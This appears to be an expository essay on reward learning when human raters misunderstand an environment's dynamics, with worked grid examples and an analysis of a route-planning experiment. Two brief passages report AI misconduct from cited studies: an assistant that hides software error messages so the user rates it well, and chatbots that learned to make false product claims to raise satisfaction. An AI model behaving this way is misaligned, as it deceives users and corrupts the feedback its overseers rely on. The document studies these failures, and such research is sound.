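# Learning a reward function from human feedback when the human holds a wrong model of the environment's dynamics

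## Rewards, dynamics and the assumption that the rater understands the environment

Reward learning is a family of machine learning methods that estimate what a person wants from what the person does or approves of. The estimate is a reward function (R), which assigns a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action. Engineers then train an agent, meaning a robot or a program, to collect as much of that reward as it can. The methods exist because people find reward functions hard to write by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats two stock examples, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which the theory of training by reward offers no guidance on what the reward should be.

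A person who rates a robot's behaviour as good or bad relies both on what they want and on what they believe the robot's actions will lead to. If that belief is wrong, the ratings will be systematically wrong too, and a program that learns only from the ratings may infer a preference the person doesn't have.

### One small grid

The usual mathematical description of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. The transition probabilities, or dynamics, give the chance T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action.

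| near detour | mid detour | far detour |
|---|---|---|
| fork | ledge | landing |
| start | hole | goal |

An agent walks from the start to the goal, one square at a time, and never turns back. Each ordinary square it enters has reward −1, the goal has 10 and the hole −100, and the walk ends at the goal or in the hole. Shaheen, West and Zhang used the same rewards in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, where people planned routes across larger grids. On firm ground, every move goes where the agent aims it. On slippery ground, a move off the ledge ends in the hole one time in three. Suppose the ground is in fact firm, which fixes the true dynamics, T.

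A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An agent that follows a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with the second multiplied by the discount factor γ, the third by γ², and so on, so that later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, the route over the ledge takes four moves and returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. The detour along the top row takes six moves and returns 1.81.

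The value V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s onward if it acts as well as possible. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity for an agent that first takes action a. The Bellman equation ties them together:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + γV(s′)], with V(s) the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a,

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Working back from the goal, the landing is worth 10 and the ledge −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so a step right from the fork is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2. A step up, toward the detour, is worth 3.12. Now put slippery ground into the same equation. The ledge is worth ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × (−100) = −28, the step right from the fork drops to −26.2, and the step up stays at 3.12. The best action has flipped, and the reward function is exactly what it was.

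People do not always take the best action, so models of them usually assume a softmax policy, which picks better actions more often:

π(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b)), summing over all actions b.

When the number β is zero, the person picks at random, and as β grows, the person comes close to always choosing the best option. At β = 1, someone who knows that the ground is firm steps right at the fork about 96 times in 100, while someone who thinks it is slippery does so less than once in a trillion. Rawat and Rust show that economists derive the same formula from a different assumption, that the person always takes the best option but has passing private reasons that the analyst cannot see.

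### Running the model backwards

Reward learning uses such a model in reverse. Given the choices, the learner (the program that estimates the rewards) searches for rewards that would have made them likely. The oldest version is inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell (1998) and Ng and Russell (2000) introduced. Its data are an expert's demonstrations of the task.

Good demonstrations are hard to get, and many later methods rely on feedback about behaviour that the person did not produce. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person picks the better of two trajectory segments. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025), the person scores a whole trajectory on a scale with a few levels. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes these kinds of feedback, along with physical corrections and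 the press of an off switch, as choices from a set of options. Each option corresponds to a trajectory or a distribution over trajectories, and the probability that the person picks it grows with the exponential of its expected reward.

Bayes' rule then turns a choice into an estimate. For a piece of feedback c,

P(R | c) ∝ P(c | R) · P(R).

The prior, P(R), is how plausible the learner considered the reward function R before seeing the feedback c. The likelihood, P(c | R), is how probable that feedback would be if R were what the person wanted. The posterior is the product of the two, rescaled so that the probabilities of all the candidate reward functions sum to one.

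The learner considers two candidate rewards on the grid. The plain reward is the one above. The ledge-averse reward is the same, except that standing on the ledge has reward −10, as if the person disliked the ledge itself. The learner starts out 90% confident in the plain reward, then sees the person steer the agent up at the fork. On firm ground, with β = 1, that choice has a probability of 4.4% under the plain reward and 99.7% under the ledge-averse reward. The posterior for the ledge-averse reward is 72% after this observation and 98% after a second one like it.

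### The matched-dynamics assumption

The dynamics entered that calculation through Q, and the learner used the true dynamics. If the person believes the ledge is slippery, they will almost certainly go up under either reward. Their choice is then no evidence for one reward over the other, and the learner should have kept the probability of the ledge-averse reward at 10%.

T_H denotes the believed dynamics, the transition probabilities the person assumes, and R_H denotes the person's true reward function. The person's choices follow the softmax of Q computed from R_H and T_H. The standard likelihood computes Q from a candidate R and the environment's actual dynamics, T. Using T in place of T_H is the matched-dynamics assumption. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this form for the likelihood of a demonstration, and describes the person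 only by the reward weights and β. Fitting this model can therefore account for a false belief only by changing the estimated weights or β.

Shaheen and colleagues find what they call the "matched-dynamics assumption" in classical inverse reinforcement learning, its maximum-entropy successors and deep learning from human preferences, where researchers often make it without recognising it. Economists call the same assumption rational expectations, meaning that people's subjective probabilities equal the real ones. It is convenient because it lets an analyst estimate the dynamics from data and treat the person's beliefs as known. Rawat and Rust call it strong and possibly dubious, and point out that even methods that never estimate the dynamics explicitly make it. As a counterexample they cite an analysis of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who trace suboptimal play to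 distorted beliefs. If professionals hold such beliefs about their own serves, there is little reason to expect more accurate beliefs from a casual user rating an unfamiliar robot.

With comparisons the assumption is harder to see. The usual formula makes the probability that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 equal to σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where G₁ and G₂ are the two returns and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). T appears nowhere in it. If the rater watches both walks to the end and judges only what happened, a wrong idea about slipperiness does no damage. The damage starts when the rater has to forecast, because the clip stops early, or the behaviour is a plan that nobody has carried out, or the rater must decide whether to step in. The off switch is the clearest case. Jeon and colleagues read a press of the switch as a preference for the halted trajectory over the one the robot was about to complete.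 But the person never sees the second trajectory and has to imagine it, with T_H. A rater who stops the agent on the firm ledge is preventing an imagined fall, and a learner that assumes matched dynamics concludes that the rater would rather have the agent stand still than reach the goal. (Models of how people compare segments differ on how much forecasting goes into the judgement.)

### Odd actions and mistaken beliefs

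Psychologists had a reason to drop the assumption early, since people drop it whenever they explain each other's behaviour. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) first modelled an onlooker who infers an actor's goal by inverting a model of rational action. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) added the actor's beliefs in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their opening example is Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He presumably wants a book and falsely believes that the library is open. He might instead be nearly sure that it is closed but need the book so badly that he goes anyway. The walk alone can't distinguish these explanations, because a stronger desire for the book can account for it as well as a stronger belief that the library is open.

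In the experiment, sixteen people watched animations of a hungry student looking for lunch among food trucks, with one of the two parking spots hidden behind a building. They rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had expected to find in the hidden spot. A model that inferred beliefs and desires jointly correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. For a variant in which the student always knows where every truck is, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.11. Assuming true beliefs is therefore still useful for guessing desires, but it works clearly worse than joint inference, and it is almost no help in predicting what people think the student believed.

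This is evidence about how onlookers explain behaviour. The students were cartoons, with no real desires to check the answers against. Their beliefs were about the hidden state of the world (which truck is parked where), while everybody knew how movement works. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, applied the same approach to preference learning. In one of their cases, a person takes a long route past a noodle shop that is closed. The best explanation includes a strong liking for noodles if the person probably thought the shop was open, but otherwise the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles.

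### Generalized reward learning and the robot vacuum

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, moved the question from demonstrations to ratings, and from beliefs about the state of the world to beliefs about the dynamics. In the problem they named generalized reward learning, the learner knows the true dynamics T and receives a set of trajectories with a person's rating of each. It must infer both the person's true reward function, R_H, and the person's belief about how the robot's actions turn out, T_H. Their solution estimates R_H and T_H together using Bayesian inference.

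Their motivating example is a robot vacuum cleaner that handles most floors but may get stuck on hardwood, which is too slippery for it to grip. Suppose it cleans the whole house except the living room, which has a hardwood floor. This is about the best the robot can do, but an owner who does not know it has trouble on hardwood marks it down for skipping a room. A learner that treats the rating as accurate searches the trajectory for something the owner dislikes, although the trajectory contains no such thing.

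A wrong belief about the environment can also make a rating too high. Suppose the vacuum drives into the living room, gets stuck, and still cleans the floor, but slowly and badly. An owner who believes it was designed to clean one room at a time thinks it is doing its job and rates it highly. That rating pushes the learner toward sending the vacuum back onto the hardwood. Gong and Zhang put both beliefs into the transition function. The belief about whether the wheels grip the floor fits there naturally, because it is about what actions lead to. The belief about cleaning one room at a time fits less well, because it seems at least partly to be about how the machine chooses what to do, which makes it a capability belief and raises separate problems.

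### How a false belief differs from noise, short-sightedness and a blocked view

Gong and Zhang stress that such ratings are biased, not just noisy. Collecting more ratings from the same misinformed owner averages out the noise but doesn't reduce the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, make this distinction exact by modelling each kind of human error as a change to a different part of the Bellman equation. Random error softens the choice of the largest Q, short-sightedness lowers γ, and a false belief about the dynamics replaces T with the transitions the person expects.

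On the grid, a noisy person who knows that the ground is firm takes the detour at most half the time, and reaches half only by choosing at random. A short-sighted person who knows it is firm doesn't prefer the detour either, because the ledge route has the higher value at every discount factor above zero. Someone who takes the detour nine times in ten must therefore have a different reward or a different belief, and we can't tell which from their behaviour on the grid alone.

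Chan and colleagues give two formulas for T_H. The first models the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their control over chance events. It raises every transition probability to a power n and rescales the results. With n = 3, a person facing a one-in-three chance of slipping off the ledge believes the chance is one in nine. With n = 5, the person believes it is one in 33 and walks onto the dangerous ledge. The second formula models optimism by inflating the probability of high-value outcomes. T_H then depends on R_H, which makes the two harder to estimate separately.

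Fitting β to a misinformed person treats their errors as noise, which does not always help. In simulations in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), fitting β improved the inferred reward when the simulated person was short-sighted, but not when the person was optimistic. Chan and colleagues, also in simulation, found that modelling a systematically biased person as merely noisy can be worse than ignoring the data and keeping the prior.

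Incomplete observation is a separate problem from a wrong model of the dynamics. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened. In its example, an assistant installs software and hides the error messages, and the user sees a clean log and assumes that all went well. This user may understand perfectly how computers respond to commands, and would rate correctly if shown the full record. The rater who thinks firm ground is slippery, by contrast, can watch every square of the walk and still misjudge the agent's next step. One person can have both problems. Lang and colleagues note that a rater could infer the unseen events from the dynamics, but a rater who infers them from T_H will fill in events that did not happen.

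## How a false belief about the dynamics changes feedback and the reward learned from it

In a smaller layout than the grid above, two paths lead from the start to the goal. The edge path takes two steps and crosses one tile beside an edge, while the detour takes six steps and stays well away from the edge. Every step, including the last, has a reward of −1. Reaching the goal adds 10, a fall subtracts 100 and ends the walk, and rewards are not discounted. The ground is firm, so the edge path returns −2 + 10 = 8 and the detour returns −6 + 10 = 4.

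The rater believes that an agent leaving the edge tile slips one time in three. They therefore value the edge path at −2 + ⅔ × 10 − ⅓ × 100, or about −28.7, and the detour still at 4. They would accept a detour of up to 38 steps to avoid the edge. Their R_H is still the same as that of someone who knows the ground is firm.

### Three routes from belief to judgement

A rater may compare the agent's actions with the policy they expected. Gong and Zhang model ratings this way. In their model, the person works out the best policy under R_H and T_H, then rates the agent higher the closer its actions are to that policy. Our rater expects the detour, so they think an agent on the edge path has gone wrong at its first step. In one of Gong and Zhang's simulations, the person believes that the robot's "up" and "down" commands are swapped. A robot heading up toward a place the person likes then gets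 a low rating, because the person thinks its command is the one for moving down. Two learners that assumed the person's beliefs were correct learned rewards that pointed the opposite way from the true ones.

When a clip stops early, the rater also has to imagine what comes next. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car speeding toward a brick wall in a clip that ends just before the crash. In a second clip, a car escapes the wall with a scrape. The first clip contains more reward, but Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second because they correctly predict the crash in the first. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a rater who predicts wrongly. A robot is looking for treasure on a grid, and the rater believes that a robot leaving on the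 left reappears on the right, next to the treasure. This rater prefers a clip in which the robot steps to the left end over one in which it makes real progress. A learner that interprets the choice using the true dynamics assigns a large reward to moving left from the leftmost cell, and the trained robot keeps pushing against the wall.

Finally, a false belief can change how a rater judges accidents that could have happened but did not. A rater who watches the agent cross the edge safely may still think it took a foolish risk. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that the standard comparison formula leaves out both these accidents and whatever happens after the clip.

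All three routes appear in the alternative formula that Knox and colleagues propose. In their model people prefer the clip with the lower regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available ones:

regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)], summing over the steps of the clip.

If G is the sum of the rewards in the clip, the same quantity can be written as

regret = V(first state) − [G + V(last state)] + L.

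L is luck, the amount by which events turned out better than expected given the actions. Knox and colleagues compute V and Q from the true dynamics, but a misinformed person can only compute them from T_H. The expected policy then affects regret through V(first state), the imagined continuation through V(last state), and the accidents through L. For a safe walk along the edge, our rater's V(first state) is 4, G is 8, V(last state) is 0 and L is 36.7, so the regret is 32.7. The detour has a regret of zero.

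### What seeing the outcome changes

If the human sees the whole walk to the goal, they have nothing left to forecast, so V(last state) is zero under any belief. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this remedy on shopping chatbots, with a large language model playing the customer. Chatbots trained on ratings from the end of the conversation learned to make false claims, for instance that a product had 8K resolution. Satisfaction rose during training while the real value of the purchases fell below zero. When the simulated customer saw how the purchase turned out before rating it, the value rose above zero. The customer's false expectations were about the products and came from the chatbot, so the experiment supports the general point about forecasts better than any claim about mistaken dynamics.

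The expected policy still matters when the rater scores one walk at a time. Suppose the edge is slippery but the rater thinks it is safe. The agent sensibly takes the detour and gets a return of 4, but the rater thinks it could have got 8 and marks it down, even though they saw the whole walk. If the rater instead compares two walks from the same start, V(first state) is the same for both and cancels.

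Accidents that did not happen still affect both kinds of feedback if the person judges decisions rather than outcomes. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. For example, a person may approve of a winning lottery ticket or of the decision not to buy one. The regret formula of Knox and colleagues reduces to the sum of rewards when two clips start in the same state, end in terminal states and have deterministic transitions. For a misinformed rater, the transitions must be deterministic in the rater's own model, so L is still 36.7 in the example even though the ground is perfectly firm.

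Watching the agent could change the belief itself, but one safe crossing is weak evidence against a risk of one in three. A rater who starts out 90% sure that the edge is slippery should still be 86% sure after seeing one safe crossing, and needs to see about ten to get down to 14%. They may never see that many, because a cautious person can stop the agent before it tries the action that would prove them wrong, as Shaheen and colleagues point out.

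### What the learner infers from the detour

Suppose the rater chooses between the two plans before anyone has carried them out, and picks the detour. The learner knows that the ground is firm and assumes that the rater knows it too. Let c be the reward for a step and e an extra reward for standing on the edge tile. The learner then needs

6c + 10 > 2c + e + 10, which simplifies to 4c > e.

The true values, c = −1 and e = 0, fail this test. Changing the penalty for a fall can't help, because nobody falls on firm ground. If edge tiles are neutral, c has to be positive, which would mean the rater enjoys walking. If c keeps its true value of −1, e has to be below −4, which would mean the rater dislikes edge tiles for their own sake. To match the strength of the preference as well, the learner needs c = 8.2 in the first case or e = −36.7 in the second. The second figure is the loss the rater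 expects from slipping, one third of the 110-point difference between reaching the goal and falling.

In the original layout, either reward makes the agent take the detour. That wastes 4 points, but the person is satisfied, so a test in the same layout would not reveal the error. Marklund and Van Roy show that when choices are based on regret, an agent trained on the distorted reward likewise acts optimally according to the person's beliefs. The error becomes a problem when the layout changes, and a learned reward is usually meant to be used somewhere new. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, note that some environments amplify even small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one.

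In an open field where the goal is two steps away and a walk may last up to 50 steps, an agent that has learned that steps are rewarding wanders around and enters the goal only on the fiftieth step. Under the person's true reward, this walk is worth −40 and the direct one 8. Even a tiny positive c would have this effect, because without discounting every extra step then adds to the learned reward.

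An agent that has learned a penalty for edge tiles behaves well in the open field but can fail at a firm footbridge. Suppose the bridge is three tiles long with a drop on each side, the goal is four steps away, and there is no other way across. Crossing is worth 6, but with a penalty of 36.7 per tile the agent values it at −104 and stays where it is. It would stay even if the penalty were only slightly above 4. If someone adds a railing, the rater no longer expects a fall and would gladly send the agent across. The agent still stays, because the learned penalty applies to the tiles whether or not the rater expects a fall.

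Which of the two rewards the learner settles on depends on what else it has seen and which features its reward function can use. Shaheen and colleagues give the preference for longer paths as their example. Choices on open ground, where the rater chooses the shorter path, would rule that reward out and leave the dislike of edges. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) reports the same kind of failure with demonstrations. In its simulations, standard inverse reinforcement learning could not recover the reward from users who had a scrambled idea of what each action did.

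### When the person overlooks a real danger

Now reverse the error. The edge really is slippery, with a one-in-three chance of a fall, and the rater thinks it is safe. They value the edge path at 8 and the detour at 4, so they choose the edge. The learner knows the risk and assumes that the rater accepted it. If a fall costs F, the choice makes sense only when

−2 + ⅔ × 10 − F/3 > 4, which gives F < 2.

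The true penalty for a fall is 100. A learner that also tries to match the strength of the preference, with β fixed at 1, infers that a fall gives a reward of 10, the same as the goal, because only then can it reproduce the rater's expectation of receiving 10 every time.

This error does harm even in the original layout, where the agent now takes a path worth −28.7 instead of one worth 4. The loss can be larger in other layouts. If the learner settles on F = 1.9, and the agent must choose between an edge path with a 50% chance of a fall and a nine-step detour, it values the edge path at about 2 and the detour at 1. It therefore takes the edge path, whose true value is −47. If the learner has concluded that the reward for a fall is 10, the agent walks into any hole that is closer than the goal.

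Hong and colleagues simulated this kind of overconfidence in grid worlds where the agent moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated person underestimated that probability and headed past lava toward a distant goal, even when a smaller reward was nearby and safe. A learner that assumed the person knew the true probability inferred the wrong reward for the goal, and its error grew with the error in the person's belief.

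### Why more of the same data doesn't help

In the example where the ground is firm but the rater fears it, two detours on the grid were enough to make the learner 98% confident in the ledge-averse reward, and further detours only strengthen the error. In the smaller layout, with β = 1, each detour multiplies the odds of an edge penalty of 10, relative to the true reward, by about 55. A learner that starts with odds of a million to one against the penalty gives it a probability of 90% after four detours.

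The correct explanation, the true reward together with a false belief, isn't among the candidates. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the learner started with, so evidence against one wrong hypothesis raises the probability of another. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest to the real distribution of the data in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution predicts samples from another. This theorem concerns predicted choices and doesn't guarantee that the learned reward is close to R_H.

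In the example, an edge penalty of 36.7 gives both paths exactly the values the rater gives them, so the learner's predictions are correct and checking their accuracy reveals no problem. If the rater chooses among detours of many lengths, the estimate of the penalty narrows around 36.7, even though the true penalty is zero. The narrowing is therefore little evidence that the estimate is right. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that when the model is wrong, the usual Bayesian intervals are no longer guaranteed to cover the truth at the stated rate.

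In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A system that models the person as enjoying boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. One that identifies the person's goal but gets their plan slightly wrong could easily predict less accurately.

A different kind of data can help separate a fear of falling from a dislike of edges. In the example of the footbridge with a railing, the rater's choice depends on which of the two they have. But a learner that doesn't model false beliefs has no particular reason to collect data on railings.

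### Why calling it noise doesn't help either

Letting the learner treat the rater as unreliable doesn't stop it from inferring the edge penalty. In the softmax model this means lowering β, which can at most make the two paths equally likely under the true reward. Each detour then has a probability of one half under the true reward and nearly one under the edge penalty, so it roughly doubles the odds in favour of the penalty. About twenty detours are enough to overcome prior odds of a million to one against it. The learner also can't freely choose such a low β if it sees the rater on open ground, where they take the short path 98 times in 100, far too often to be choosing at random.

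Steinhardt and Evans ran a small simulation of a learner that can treat a person's systematic error as random noise. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. Her error is procrastination rather than a false belief about the dynamics, but the learner has the same difficulty because it assumes that she plans optimally, apart from random noise whose level it estimates. After six days, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it on the last day, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began, so it never infers that she cares.

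One refinement is to let the noise level vary between judgements. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a single β is inadequate for real feedback, and uses a language model to estimate how likely each judgement is to be biased. This improved the learned rewards even when the detection was imperfect. But the gain is probably limited when the person has a false belief about the dynamics. If the learner discounts every judgement about edges, it avoids the wrong conclusion but has no evidence left about what the person wants near them.

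Pooling feedback from many raters cancels their errors only if those errors scatter around the truth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a persistent shift in one direction survives pooling even if the raters never influence each other. They have not yet tested their hypothesis, which is about raters working under stress, but the statistical argument also applies to false beliefs about the dynamics that raters share.

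On firm ground the real chance of slipping is zero, so every mistaken rater overestimates it and the errors can't average out. Suppose half the raters know that the ground is firm and half believe in the one-in-three risk. Together they choose the detour about 51% of the time. A learner that fits one reward to all of them, with β = 1 and no penalty for edges, infers that steps carry no penalty, which is true of none of the raters.

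## An experiment on whether people's feedback follows their beliefs about the dynamics

The calculations above assume that a person who thinks the edge is slippery will give feedback that steers the agent away from it. This is plausible, but researchers had mostly taken it for granted in tasks with many steps. Shaheen and colleagues tested it in a randomized trial with 211 people, published in August 2026. In the closest earlier work, Dandekar and colleagues used driving videos to study beliefs about capability, and Gong and Zhang's Coffee Robot study used people's ratings to test an estimation method.

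### Planning a route for Elfie

Participants helped Elfie the Elf plan a route to a cookie without falling into a hole. Each of the 20 maps was a 6-by-12 grid with 12 to 25 holes. For each map, the researchers computed the best policy for firm ground and the best policy for ground where an agent beside a hole slips into it one time in three. They built the maps so that the two best routes share their first three steps and then separate widely.

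Each participant first saw two versions of the landscape, one with dry yellow grass and one with ice and snow, and was then randomly assigned one of them for the rest of the study. Participants looked at a plan that ran along the cliff edge and a plan that kept away from it, rated from 1 to 5 how likely Elfie was to slip on each, and drew their own route. The ratings and routes recorded what people believed and how they planned before the main manipulation.

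A second random draw decided which of two texts participants read next. In the "safe" text, the ground was stable and Elfie would not slip beside an edge. In the "danger" text, the ground was extremely slippery and sloped toward the cliffs. Some people therefore read that ice was safe, and others that dry grass was dangerous. The goal was the same in both texts. Participants then rated the edge plan again, and the study uses this second rating as its measure of T_H.

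People then played three games in random order, with five scored rounds each. In the comparison game, they chose between two plans, one based on each policy. In the correction game, they dragged points on a finished plan to change it. In the stopping game, they could place up to five obstacles, and Elfie kept her route as far as the obstacle and replanned from there. This intervention is looser than a real off switch because it produces a complete route instead of a halt.

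Since every game produced a route, Shaheen and colleagues could score all three on one scale. They measured how far each route lay from sample routes for firm ground and for slippery ground, using dynamic time warping, a distance between paths that allows for differences in length and pace. The score is

Y = [d(firm) + 125 − d(slippery)] / 2,

where d is the average distance over the five rounds and 125 is the distance between a straight route and one that follows the perimeter. If the two model routes on a map are 125 apart, a person who copies the firm-ground route scores 0 and a person who copies the slippery-ground route scores 125.

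Elfie never walked any of these routes, because watching her slip, or not slip, could have changed participants' beliefs halfway through. The researchers told participants in advance that she would not walk, and excluded anyone who failed three times to answer two questions about this. Every judgement was therefore a forecast, and the effect would probably be smaller among people who watch completed walks. There was also no fact about whether Elfie would have slipped, so strictly speaking nobody in the study held a false belief. The experiment tests whether feedback follows belief, regardless of whether the belief is true.

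### Splitting an effect into two parts

Suppose that people who read the danger text choose wider routes than people who read the safe text. The text may have changed what they think about slipping, or it may have worked in some other way, for instance by making them nervous. Mediation analysis tries to separate the two. Let X be the text, M the slip rating (the "mediator") and Y the feedback score. Kisbu-Sakarya, MacKinnon and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables*, give the basic model as three equations for the average values:

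Y = i₁ + cX

M = i₂ + aX

Y = i₃ + c′X + bM

The three i's are constants. The total effect of the text on feedback is c, and its effect on the slip rating is a. The number b is the difference in feedback that goes with a difference of one unit in the rating, among people who read the same text. The direct effect, c′, is the difference the text makes among people who gave the same rating. Putting the second equation into the third gives

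Y = (i₃ + bi₂) + (c′ + ab)X,

so c = c′ + ab. The product ab is the indirect effect, the part of the change in feedback that runs through the belief. If beliefs about slipping had no influence on feedback, b and therefore ab would be zero, however strongly the text changed the ratings.

Shaheen and colleagues fitted these equations separately for people who saw grass and people who saw ice. They adjusted for the order of the games and for the slip ratings and route from before the text.

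| | Grass | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the text on the slip rating (a) | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Slip rating and feedback (b) | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect (ab) | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% interval for ab | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect (c′) | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The minus signs come from the coding. A high M means the person thinks a slip is likely, and a high Y means the route suits slippery ground. The researchers do not say how they coded the two texts, but the signs make sense only if X is higher for the safe text than for the danger text. In that case, a is negative because the safe text lowers the slip rating, and b is positive because people who expect a slip plan more cautiously. Their product is negative, which means the safe text moves routes closer to the edge by making people think a slip is less likely. The opposite coding would make a, ab and c′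 positive and leave b unchanged.

The ratings and feedback scores are in standard deviations. On grass, people who read the safe text rated a slip 1.33 standard deviations less likely than people who read the danger text did (a). Each standard deviation in the rating was associated with a difference of 0.448 in the feedback score (b). The indirect effect is the product of a and b, −0.593. The researchers computed its interval by drawing 20,000 random pairs of a and b around their estimates and multiplying each pair. Both intervals exclude zero.

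Adding the direct effect gives a total of about −1.07 on grass and −0.99 on ice. The choice of text moved feedback by roughly one standard deviation in either landscape, a large effect for a few sentences. The slip rating mediated a little over half of this effect on grass and a third on ice.

### The three games and the two landscapes

The researchers found no sign that either the belief or the text mattered more in one game than in another (the smallest p-value for such a difference was 0.120). They conclude that switching feedback formats, for example from comparisons to corrections, would not remove the problem. That seems right as a warning, since a designer has no reason to expect any of these formats to avoid it. The result is weaker evidence that the effect is equally large in all three formats, because the experiment may have had too few participants to detect a difference.

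The indirect effect was 0.267 larger on grass than on ice, with an interval from −0.641 to 0.102 for the difference. Shaheen and colleagues take the inclusion of zero as confirming that the effect is robust to the pictures, but the interval also includes a difference bigger than the entire indirect effect on grass. The data support an effect in both landscapes but leave open how much its size differs between them.

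### How secure the path through belief is

Because each person read a randomly assigned text, the text's effect on the ratings and its total effect on feedback are causal. The ratings themselves were not randomized, and as Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues point out, randomizing the treatment leaves the link between mediator and outcome open to confounding. Here, a third factor may influence both ratings and feedback. For example, a timid person might rate every edge as slippery and also plan wide routes out of habit. Adjusting for earlier ratings and routes should remove much of this confounding.

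It can't remove a factor that the text itself created. The danger text opened with a warning in capital letters to be careful, and the safe text with the word "Relax". If the warning frightened some readers more than others, those readers might have rated a slip as more likely and also kept Elfie away from edges because edges now made them uneasy. That unease would be part of R_H, which the researchers meant to hold fixed, and the analysis would attribute part of its effect to belief. In simulations by Kisbu-Sakarya and colleagues, leaving out a confounder of this kind biased the estimates under every method of analysis they tried. They recommend manipulating the mediator itself where feasible.

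Measurement error biases the estimate in the opposite direction. A single rating of one plan on a five-point scale is a rough measure of what someone believes about a whole landscape. Random error in the mediator usually makes b too small, so some of the influence of belief is counted in the direct effect. *Measurement error, time lag, unmeasured confounding* notes that mediation studies rarely discuss either problem. The split into a half or a third is therefore uncertain, because the direct effect could be partly fear and partly belief that the rating missed.

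### Belief or compliance

Participants in experiments often try to do what they think the researcher wants. Someone who has just read that edges are dangerous can guess what sort of route the researcher expects. Shaheen and colleagues respond that they wrote the texts as descriptions of the environment, not as instructions, so no text told people to choose the longer path.

This helps only up to a point. The slip question came right after a text that nearly gave the answer, so some people's ratings may have measured reading comprehension rather than belief. A participant eager to please would give the expected rating and then the expected routes, and that alone would produce a positive b. Participants may also have accepted the slippery ground as a rule of the game. They would then be planning with the T_H they had been given. That would still show that people work out feedback from a model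 of the dynamics and change the feedback when the model changes, but not that a belief they sincerely hold, and may never have put into words, has the same influence.

In both landscapes, the slip ratings people gave before reading the text still predicted the ratings they gave after it, which is evidence that they did not simply replace their own view with the one on the screen.

The experiment also tested only a large difference in beliefs. Participants read that edges were either completely safe or dangerous, whereas a real user might be wrong about something subtler, such as how much a robot's wheels slip on a wet floor. Smaller errors should have smaller effects, but the experiment didn't measure how much smaller. About 97% of the participants were affiliated with Arizona State University, most were undergraduates, and their average age was 20. I would worry less about this narrow sample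 than about the size of the difference in beliefs, because planning around a hole takes little specialised skill.

Finally, Shaheen and colleagues did not train a learner on the feedback, so it is unknown how wrong the learned reward would have been. The claim that shifted feedback distorts the learned reward still rests on theory and simulation. The researchers have made the anonymised data public, so someone could train a learner on it.

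### Mistaken physics without an experimenter

Outside a laboratory, nobody gives raters a text about slippery tiles, so whether the problem matters in practice depends on whether they already hold wrong beliefs of their own. Psychologists have documented such beliefs for decades. Caramazza, McCloskey and Green (1981) asked people to draw the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the cord. At the top of the swing the weight is momentarily still, so it falls straight down. *Evidence of weight-based representations of gravitational motion* (Vicovaro, Noventa and colleagues, 2021) reports that about a third of the participants expected it to follow a curve. *Naive physics*, a 1980 Christian Science Monitor report on related work by the same three psychologists, describes students who still thought about motion much as medieval scholars did, even after taking physics courses.

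Smith, Battaglia and Vul later repeated the pendulum drawings with 32 students in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, and only seven drew roughly correct paths. But the same students had also played two computer games, in which they moved a bucket to catch the falling ball or chose when to cut the cord, and a model with correct physics and some noise best fit the play of 24 of them. A student's drawings hardly predicted where they put the bucket (average correlation 0.17).

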